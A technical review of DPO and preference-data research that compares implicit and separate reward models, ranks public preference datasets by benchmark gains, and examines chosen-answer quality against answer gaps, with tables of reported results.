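The main comparison comes from Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained DPO models and separate reward models, which have an extra layer that outputs a single score, on the same pairs and from the same language models. The base models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model was trained on pairs from one of three sources, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. It then ranked held-out pairs from that source and pairs from five other datasets: the two other sources, the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, Nectar (chat answers ranked by GPT-4) and WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum, compared by people).

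On the source dataset, the two methods were about equally accurate, with a mean of 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the separate reward model, which was more accurate in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of runs, with a mean of 66.3% against 63.5% for the implicit reward. Lin and colleagues report a mean difference of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7 across all their tests on unfamiliar data.

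When moved to another dataset, the implicit reward lost about 13 points on average and the separate model lost about 10, so most of the implicit reward's drop was not specific to DPO. The results for Gemma-2B show that the size of the drop depended heavily on which datasets were involved.

| Source | Scored by | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Arena | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
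| UltraFeedback | Implicit reward | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.1 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Separate model | 77.7 | 58.0 | 74.4 | 69.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Implicit reward | 60.1 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Separate model | 63.9 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| Arena | Implicit reward | 67.0 | 52.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 55.2 |
| Arena | Separate model | 66.2 | 54.2 | 74.1 | 67.8 | 59.1 | 58.7 |

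Models trained on UltraFeedback ranked Arena's pairs almost as accurately as models trained on Arena did, perhaps because UltraFeedback is several times larger. On HH-RLHF, however, the same models were only 7 or 8 points above chance. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern with three other base models. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the models' implicit rewards ranked 71% to 81% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 53% to 60% of HH-RLHF pairs. On HelpSteer2, a later version of the human-rated HelpSteer, they ranked 64% to 68% of pairs correctly. The low scores on HH-RLHF therefore don't show that models trained on GPT-4's labels are generally bad at predicting human labels.

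The implicit reward was ahead in four of the 15 cross-dataset comparisons in the table, although one of those leads was less than a tenth of a point. The "over 90%" figure is presumably based on each run's average over its five target datasets. Lin and colleagues point to the Arena-trained model, whose implicit reward was about one point ahead on UltraFeedback and Nectar. They note that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, whereas going from HH-RLHF to Nectar or Arena is a larger shift, and there the implicit reward trailed the separate model by about 5 points. But similarity between datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the UltraFeedback-trained implicit reward trailed by more than 4 points on Nectar, which takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback.

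The differences between DPO models and separate reward models are much larger in comparisons that don't control for training data. In *RewardBench* (2024), Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues tested public models on older preference datasets, including SHP and Reddit summaries. DPO models mostly scored around 50%, while the leading separate reward models scored 71% to 75%. Some, but not all, of the separate models had been trained on those datasets. On the *RMGAP* (2026) benchmark, the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for a separate reward model of the same size. These models differ in training data as well as method, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the method explains only a small part of such gaps.

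### New prompts, new answers and repeated training

Lin and colleagues also tried to change the prompts and the answers separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on comparisons of news summaries labelled by the same people. To change the answers, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on new answers to its test prompts, written by two versions of Llama-3-8B and labelled by GPT-4 using UltraFeedback's procedure. The separate reward model was more accurate than the DPO model in both tests.

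Neither test completely isolates its cause. A summary of a news article differs in content and wording from a summary of a Reddit post, so the first test changed the answers too. In the second test, the separate model was already ahead on the original answers, by 77.5% to 74.8% with Gemma-2B and UltraFeedback (averaged over three runs), and some of its lead on the new answers must reflect that.

The same applies to their test of repeated training. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%. Then the model wrote eight answers to each prompt in a new set, a scorer picked the best and worst, and the model trained on those pairs. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.86% with the separate reward model as the scorer and 11.13% with the implicit reward.

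The additional rounds gained 3.8 points with the separate model's labels and 1.0 with the implicit reward's. This could be because the separate model generalises better and so gives better training data, or because it was a better scorer from the outset. In either case, a separate reward model is worth training for the better labels, since one of this size took little compute, about 12 GPU-hours.

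### Why wording may matter more for implicit rewards

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words of an answer. A separate reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Suppose that training changes only the final scoring layer. One training step on a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ then changes the score of some other answer $y$ by approximately

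$$\Delta r(y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_y,\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the representation of a prompt and answer together, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly. The angle brackets measure how closely two representations align. An answer's score rises if its representation aligns better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's, regardless of its wording.

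An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which add up to one at each position. So if training makes "Pectinex" more likely in the raspberry answer, it can make "enzymes" less likely in the same place, although both words would give the cook useful advice. In Razin and colleagues' equations, tokens shared with the chosen answer help raise a new answer's reward, but different tokens that would fit the same position can lower it. The researchers prove that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training, while a separate reward model can still rank them correctly.

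In one experiment, small models were trained on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected answers disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Separate reward models and the DPO models' implicit rewards both ranked all the original answers correctly. When the answers were reworded without changing their meaning, for example to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

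An accuracy of 2% means the ranking was almost completely reversed. The specific wording may have contributed, since both of the new agreeing answers began with "My", as did half of the original disagreeing ones. The model would still be relying on surface wording in that case, but rewording an ordinary answer may reduce accuracy much less.

Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish.

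| Source | Test data | Separate model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback variants and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

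The mathematics result supports the theory well. On a second set of mathematical solutions, the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 97% to chance, while the separate model's stayed near 100%. The UltraFeedback result is weaker evidence, because rewording and translation lowered the separate model's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4. Razin and colleagues in effect attribute the gap on held-out pairs to wording too, since those answers also use different words from the training answers. That could be right, but the implicit reward may also have learned less from 2,000 pairs. Lin and colleagues, who used much larger training sets, found no overall gap on held-out pairs.

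Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations. In their graph experiment, the model learned to recognise valid routes without being able to write any. This is evidence against some researchers' suspicion that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The gap also remained when Razin and colleagues trained implicit rewards without a reference model, and when they gave separate reward models the representations of every token in the answer.

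### Conflicting results on maths and code

On maths and code, the UltraFeedback-trained implicit rewards in Razin and colleagues' experiments were 10 points ahead. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found an advantage for implicit rewards. Its benchmark covers chat, safety, maths and code, and many of the wrong answers contain subtle errors. It compared 13-billion-parameter Tülu models trained on the same preference data. The implicit reward was more accurate for all four training sets, with 62.1% against 60.1% for HH-RLHF and 57.5% against 52.2% for Chatbot Arena. Without the reference model, the DPO models' accuracy fell to between 44.6% and 54.4%.

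Lin and colleagues got the opposite result on RewardBench's maths and code questions with Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback. The separate reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. After training on Arena, however, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the separate reward model 62.0%.

The implicit reward's accuracy was similar in Razin and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment and in these two runs (72% to 74%), while the separate model's ranged from 62% to 83%. The amount of training data might explain this difference. The separate model did badly when trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or Arena's 22,000, but well when trained on the much larger full UltraFeedback set. This is a guess, because the two papers used different base models and their test questions only partly overlapped. Training both kinds of scorer on increasingly large samples of UltraFeedback would test it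 directly.

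## Which preference datasets give the largest gains under the same training?

A fair comparison of preference datasets uses the same starting model, training settings and tests for every dataset. Two studies have done this with enough datasets to rank them, and both measured transfer with general benchmarks. UltraFeedback came first in the older study. In the newer one, the Tülu 3 mixture came first for all eight models, but it includes UltraFeedback and was by far the largest dataset.

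### The 2024 comparison

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and trained a separate copy with DPO on each of 14 datasets. Training on UltraFeedback raised the model's average benchmark score from 56.8 to 61.0. Most of the gain came from instruction following and truthfulness, while scores on factual knowledge barely moved. This is unsurprising, because a model can learn which of two answers to favour without learning new facts.

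Training on Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. A user who asks for something harmful will probably vote for the answer that complies, so DPO on such votes would teach a model to refuse less often.

Ivison and colleagues concluded that rating several aspects of an answer separately works better than giving one overall label, which fits UltraFeedback, with its four separate scores. They also concluded that synthetic datasets work better than human-labelled ones, but this is harder to establish because the datasets also differed in prompts, answers and size. The human-rated HelpSteer, for example, is much smaller than UltraFeedback.

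### Five datasets and eight models

A post announcing *Tülu 3* criticised open developers for relying mostly on UltraFeedback for too long. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) instead used the larger Tülu 3 mixture for models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, describes a four-stage recipe: collecting prompts, SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For the preference stage, Ai2 deliberately included some prompts the model had already seen during SFT.

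*When Data is the Algorithm* compared the Tülu 3 preference mixture with four other public datasets. The researchers ran SFT on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the Tülu 3 SFT data, then trained a separate copy of each resulting model on each preference dataset. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboards and two sets of programming problems, none of which needs an LLM judge. The table gives the average score over all 14, with the change from the SFT model in brackets.

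| Dataset | Contents | Pairs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | General prompts from more than seven datasets | 272,898 | 53.96 (+3.87) | 59.56 (+3.01) |
| ORPO mix | High-scoring pairs from several public datasets | 44,218 | 52.09 (+2.00) | 58.52 (+1.97) |
| UltraFeedback | General prompts, labelled by GPT-4 | About 60,000 | 51.39 (+1.30) | 58.39 (+1.84) |
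| HelpSteer2 | General prompts, rated by people | About 10,700 | 50.44 (+0.35) | 57.02 (+0.47) |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Correct programs and copies with added bugs | About 55,000 | 50.16 (+0.07) | 58.11 (+1.56) |

The ORPO mix is named after the ORPO training method, but here the researchers used it for DPO. It came second for both models. On Qwen, it led UltraFeedback by 0.13 points, about the gain from solving three more of the 164 problems in HumanEval, one of the two programming tests. Without those tests, UltraFeedback would be slightly ahead on Qwen, at 56.95 against 56.79. The study reports one score per model and dataset, with no repeated runs, so it can't show which of the two is better on Qwen. The order of the bottom two datasets also depended on the base model. HelpSteer2 beat the code pairs on Llama but trailed them by more than a point on Qwen.

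The researchers repeated the comparison on six smaller or less well-known open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and different SFT data. The Tülu 3 mixture gave the highest average of the five datasets on every model. It improved on SFT by 1.3 to 4.3 points and led the runner-up by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

It is unclear whether UltraFeedback or the ORPO mix was the runner-up, because their scores are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables. The discrepancy makes a large difference for SmolLM-3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, because one dataset raised its average from 46.6 to 49.6 and the other lowered it to 45.7.

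### Which scores improved

The results differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the change in seven of the scores relative to the SFT model, with Llama's first and Qwen's second.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 | ORPO mix | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | +1.2 / +0.7 | 0.0 / +0.7 | +0.2 / +0.9 | −0.3 / 0.0 | −2.3 / +0.4 |
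| TruthfulQA | +9.9 / +2.8 | +5.4 / +1.9 | +3.4 / +2.3 | +0.6 / +0.6 | +9.3 / +0.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | +4.4 / +1.9 | −0.3 / +0.2 | +1.9 / +1.0 | +0.8 / +0.3 | −7.0 / +0.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | +7.9 / +10.0 | −0.8 / +5.0 | −0.9 / +7.7 | +1.5 / +2.1 | −2.6 / +3.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.3 / +5.6 | +5.8 / +6.1 | +2.3 / +3.7 | +0.7 / +0.6 | +0.2 / +1.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | +10.6 / +6.9 | +8.3 / +5.7 | +6.7 / +3.0 | +2.8 / +1.5 | +3.0 / +0.1 |
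| HumanEval (programming) | +9.3 / +7.8 | +6.7 / +6.0 | +3.7 / +3.4 | +1.2 / +3.6 | +12.8 / +11.9 |

Knowledge scores barely changed, as Ivison and colleagues also found. On Llama, four benchmarks (MATH, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and IFEval) accounted for 70% of the Tülu 3 mixture's total gain. The ORPO mix was the best dataset for school maths on both models, even though the Tülu 3 mixture is six times larger.

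Testing a preference dataset on one base model can give the wrong idea of its effect on another. On IFEval, which tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, UltraFeedback raised Qwen's score by 7.7 points but lowered Llama's by 0.9, although both models had the same SFT data and DPO settings. Llama started about four points higher, but it still had room to improve, since the Tülu 3 mixture raised its score from 72.5% to 80.4%.

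Some of the gains in mathematics scores may not reflect better mathematics. UltraFeedback raised Llama's MATH score from 12.1% to 18.8%, although fewer than 4% of the dataset's prompts are mathematical. Even the code pairs added three points. The model may have learned to format its answers so that the scoring program could read them, or to work through problems more carefully. Checking the answers by hand, before and after DPO, would show how many of those newly marked correct were already right but badly formatted.

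The 14 benchmarks don't cover safety or languages other than English, so they would not have detected damage like the 34-point loss of safety from the Chatbot Arena votes. They would also have missed the multilingual losses reported in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post about Zephyr and the first DPO version of Tülu 2. Both models had trained on UltraFeedback, and DPO sharply lowered their scores on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages. The Tülu 3 mixture is about 12% non-English, compared with 1% to 4% for the other datasets, so a multilingual test might have widened its lead.

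### What code-only pairs teach

In Code-Preference-Pairs, the chosen answer is a working program with explanations, and the rejected answer is a version with bugs added on purpose. This dataset gave the highest HumanEval score of the five datasets for all eight models. For the weakest model, SmolLM-2, that meant solving about four problems instead of two.

Qwen's average gain of 1.56 points came almost entirely from the two programming tests, HumanEval and HumanEval+, which runs the same problems with more test cases. Its average on the other twelve benchmarks rose by only 0.03 points. Llama improved about as much at programming but got worse on many of the other twelve, and its average on them fell by 1.6 points. The largest drop was on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%.

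These results show very limited transfer from code to other tasks. Averages can also be misleading, since Llama's stayed almost level while its programming improved greatly and its common-sense reasoning got worse. The code pairs would have ranked higher if more programming tests had been included.

For most developers, the Tülu 3 mixture is the better choice even for programming. Its HumanEval gain was 73% as large as the code pairs' gain for Llama and 66% as large for Qwen, and it also improved most other scores. About an eighth of its pairs, roughly 34,000, concern code.

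### Dataset size and training settings

The study used the same training settings for every dataset within each model. This prevents researchers from tuning more carefully for a favoured dataset, but it doesn't give every dataset an equal chance, because smaller datasets provide fewer training steps. Llama and Qwen made one pass through each dataset in batches of 128 pairs, which meant about 2,130 steps for the Tülu 3 mixture, 470 for UltraFeedback and 83 for HelpSteer2. At a very low learning rate (which sets the size of each step), HelpSteer2's 83 or so steps may hardly change a model, however good the data.

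Results from OLMo-2-1B, one of the smaller models, give some support for this explanation. It was trained with five times Llama's learning rate and a tenth of its beta, so each step could move it further. HelpSteer2 raised its average by 1.7 points, more than for any of the other seven models. That was 39% of the gain from the Tülu 3 mixture on the same model, compared with 9% on Llama. But SmolLM-2, which was trained with twice Llama's learning rate and two passes through the data, lost 0.4 points with HelpSteer2. Training one model on HelpSteer2 at several learning rates would be a better test.

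Dataset size doesn't explain the whole ranking. The ORPO mix has fewer pairs than UltraFeedback but did better on Llama. UltraMix, which the researchers built mostly from selected Tülu 3 pairs, is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mixture but scored higher on all eight models.

Beta is harder to compare across datasets here, because the study used a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

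$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \cdot \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

For Llama and Qwen, beta was 5. This equals a beta of 0.1 in the standard loss for a 50-token answer, but 0.01 for a 500-token answer. Models trained on datasets with longer answers could therefore move further from the reference model, even though beta was nominally the same. Liu and colleagues found that changing beta by this much altered win rates by a few points, which is comparable to the differences between datasets.

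The settings may also have favoured the Tülu 3 mixture. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers took them from the Tülu 3 project, whose developers presumably chose values that suited their own data. That project also built the mixture for Llama 3.1 models. Some of its answers came from Tülu models, so they are close to what Llama would write after SFT on the Tülu data. These advantages can't explain all of the mixture's lead, because it also came first on models that had different SFT data and used their own developers' settings.

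Human labels may not explain HelpSteer2's low rank. The researchers also trained Llama and Qwen on the single-turn part of HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels. Averaged over the two leaderboards, HelpSteer3 improved each model by 1.3 points, while HelpSteer2 improved Llama by 0.3 and Qwen by 0.2. UltraFeedback improved them by 1.3 and 1.7. The HelpSteer3 runs used settings from that dataset's developers, so either better data or better settings could explain its larger gains over HelpSteer2. Either way, a human-labelled dataset came close to UltraFeedback, which weakens Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic data is better.

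The datasets also overlap. The Tülu 3 mixture contains UltraFeedback prompts with different answers, and the researchers describe most of the differences between the answers as minor and stylistic. Ranking the two datasets therefore largely tests the effect of adding about 210,000 other pairs to something like UltraFeedback. To find out which dataset has better pairs, one could draw 10,000 at random from each, remove shared prompts, and tune the learning rate and beta separately for each sample.

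### Benchmark questions in the training data

Some of UltraFeedback's original prompts come from TruthfulQA, so training on them exposes a model to test questions. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a Hugging Face discussion, the Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert warned that this probably inflated scores. Interconnects lists Zephyr and the first DPO version of Tülu 2 among the affected models, and notes that both had some of the best TruthfulQA scores. It also suggests there may be a subtler overlap, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and then judged the models trained on it.

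The data company Argilla has published a version without the TruthfulQA prompts, according to Hugging Face's *Preference Datasets for DPO*. Ivison and colleagues also left those prompts out, so training on them can't explain the gain in truthfulness the team found.

*When Data is the Algorithm* does not describe removing the TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback, although TruthfulQA is one of the paper's 14 benchmarks. UltraFeedback's gains of 3.4 points on Llama and 2.3 on Qwen are therefore not reliable evidence of greater truthfulness. The Tülu 3 mixture is less of a concern because the name of its UltraFeedback part on Hugging Face includes "cleaned", which suggests that Ai2 started from a version without those questions.

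Practice on the questions also can't be the main reason TruthfulQA scores rise. The code pairs, which are all programming problems, raised Llama's score by 9.3 points, nearly three times as much as UltraFeedback did. In the leaderboard's version of the test, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to prepared true answers compared with false ones. Many of the false answers are things people often say, so a model that becomes worse at predicting ordinary text might score higher without knowing more.

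Llama's other results after training on code fit this explanation. Its score fell by 7 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. But the Tülu 3 mixture raised scores on both HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, so the TruthfulQA gain from that mixture needs a different explanation. Testing the models on answers they write themselves would help show whether they had become more truthful.

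Excluding TruthfulQA, given the doubts about it, doesn't change the order of the five datasets on either Llama or Qwen. UltraFeedback's average gain on Llama falls only from 1.30 to 1.14 points, but the code pairs' tiny gain on Llama becomes a loss of 0.64 points.

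## Does the quality of the chosen answer matter more than the gap between the two answers?

Many developers build preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several sampled answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with four answers per prompt. The method produces both a good chosen answer and a wide gap, so its success doesn't show which of the two helped. This matters for the cost of building a dataset, because good chosen answers usually come from strong models or skilled people, whereas a gap only requires a second, worse answer.

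Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They support this with a formula for the model that DPO would produce if training were perfect, and with experiments that vary one answer while holding the other fixed. The experiments support the conclusion better than the formula does.

### The optimum of the DPO loss

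For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that the chosen answer is $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that the rejected answer is $y$. Pan and colleagues assume that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. Pairs that favour answer $a$ over answer $b$ then occur with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with the opposite label with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that $a$ beats $b$ in the data.

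The DPO loss is lowest when the model's implied odds match the odds in the data. In DPO, the logarithm of the implied odds is the difference between the two implicit rewards, so at the optimum

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

This is true of every two answers if each answer's implicit reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. The implicit reward is also $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by definition. Setting the two equal, dividing by beta and removing the logarithm gives

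$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that a constant scales the results to add up to one. Pan and colleagues derive the same formula with calculus, without assuming that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one poor, one fair and one good, and that the rejected answers have the same distribution as the reference model's answers.

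| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected answers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen answers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Optimum with a beta of 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimum with a beta of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Optimum with a beta of 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

With a beta of 1, the reference and rejected probabilities cancel, and the optimum equals the distribution of the chosen answers. A beta of 0.5 squares the ratios, so the three products are 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25. Dividing each by their sum, 1.63, gives the values in the table. The model would then write the good answer 77% of the time, although only half of the chosen answers were good.

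Pan and colleagues cite the case where beta is 1 to argue that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve, and they call it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than those. But their experiments use a beta of 0.1, and at that value the optimal model in this example almost always gives the good answer. The formula therefore doesn't limit a model to the average quality of the chosen answers, and in this example the only limit is the best answer available.

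The formula also gives rejected answers as much influence as chosen ones, because halving an answer's rejected probability has the same effect as doubling its chosen probability. If the rejected answers in the example were 20% poor, 50% fair and 30% good, the optimum with a beta of 1 would be about 49% poor, 18% fair and 33% good. The poor answer would remain common because it appears equally often among the chosen and rejected answers. Pan and colleagues make a narrower claim that does follow: two sets of rejected answers can lead to similar models if they differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen ones. Replacing bad rejected answers with terrible ones may therefore change little.

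In real datasets, answers run to hundreds of tokens and almost every answer appears only once, so its ratio is either infinite or zero. Training stops long before the model reaches such an optimum. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which direction DPO pushes a model than for predicting where the model ends up.

### Answers that are missing from the data

Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that an answer absent from the preference data keeps its probability during training. They infer that DPO can promote high-quality answers only if the dataset contains them. However, training on the Reddit pairs substantially changed how Llama summarised news, although those pairs contained no news summaries. The theorem would rule out any such transfer if it applied literally to real models.

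The proof treats the model as a lookup table, in which training can adjust each answer's log ratio without changing the others. A real model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so a training step that favours one clear summary can make other clear summaries more likely too. The theorem is not exactly true even for a lookup table, because probabilities must add up to one. If a training step raises the chosen answer from 40% to 60% and lowers the rejected answer from 40% to 22%, the only other possible answer must fall from 20% to 18%.

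*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how far a real model can go beyond its training data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in the data had more than three. SFT on the same three-heading answers lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

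The model learned a direction, "more headings", and ended up using far more of them than either answer did. This contradicts both the theorem and the idea that a model can't exceed its chosen answers. The extra headings hardly improve quality, but the result shows that the same mechanism could also make a model exceed its chosen answers in useful respects.

### Experiments that vary one answer at a time

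Pan and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 SFT model with 8 billion parameters. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the model with DPO on different pairs of these answers and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on two benchmarks that need no judge. Reward-model scores can be negative, and higher is better.

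| Chosen / rejected | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
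| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

When the worst answers were used as the rejected ones, raising the chosen answers from low to best added 10.7 points to the win rate. This also widened the gap, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. Comparing "best / high" with "high / worst" separates them better. "Best / high" has better chosen answers but a smaller gap (2.3 points, against 5.3), and its win rate was 2.7 points higher.

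Rejected answers still made a difference. Pan and colleagues see no steady trend when the chosen answers stay fixed, but on UltraFeedback both the win rate and the IFEval score rose at every step as the rejected answers got worse, with the win rate gaining 2.9 points in total. There was no such trend on a second set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations. Win rates there ranged from 19.2% to 20.9% with the best answers fixed as chosen, and from 15.2% to 20.9% with the worst fixed as rejected. All the models trained on Open Assistant scored lower on IFEval than the SFT model.

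A second experiment built UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal gaps at different quality levels. It also swapped rejected answers between datasets, which changed the gap but not the chosen answers.

| Dataset | Mean score, chosen | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| Worse chosen, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
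| Better chosen, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| Worse chosen, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| First row's chosen answers, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Third row's chosen answers, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |

The quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap. Better chosen answers raised the win rate by 8.7 and 7.1 points when the gaps were nearly equal, while a larger gap raised it by 1.4 and 0.8 points when the chosen answers were identical. Quality and gap didn't change by equal amounts in reward-model score, but quality still mattered more after adjusting for this. Each reward-model point of chosen-answer quality came with a win-rate increase of 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each reward-model point of gap.

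This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap in this setting. But the advantage was much smaller on the benchmarks without a judge, at 0.7 to 3.1 points. The smallest average gap between the two answers was 1.3 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs whose answers are almost equally good.

### Imitation and contrast

Since the chosen answers matter, SFT on them alone might do as much as DPO. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that DPO becomes similar to SFT on the chosen answers when the rejected answers are fresh samples from the model in training. At the start of training, lowering the probability of the model's own samples has no effect on average, so DPO mainly raises the probability of the chosen answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, SFT on the best answers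 gave a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with fresh rejected answers gave 37.6%.

Most of the gain on AlpacaEval could therefore have come from imitating the chosen answers. But ordinary DPO, with the same chosen answers and the worst answers as the rejected ones, did better than SFT on all five benchmarks. Its lead was only 0.7 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on GSM8K, but 3.2 on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. The model seems to have learned something from the rejected answers that it did not learn from imitation, although the SFT run used a different learning rate.

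Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, combined the two kinds of training. They first split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates fell as the gap shrank. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap either, because a wide gap tends to come with a good chosen answer. A gap of three points on a five-point scale requires a chosen answer that scores at least four.

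MixDPO trains on the pairs with the widest gaps first, then switches to SFT on the chosen answers of the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.7% for the starting model, 9.4% after DPO on all pairs and 14.4% after MixDPO. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 2.4%, 5.1% and 7.7%. A chosen answer can thus be worth imitating even when it is barely better than the rejected one and the comparison is too unclear for DPO to use.

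MixDPO's gains are fragile, though. Raising the threshold so that about half of the pairs went to SFT cut LLaMA's win rate back to its starting value of 3.8%. If imitating good chosen answers were all that mattered, giving more pairs to SFT should not have erased the gains. MixDPO also scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark (16.6% against 20.4%).
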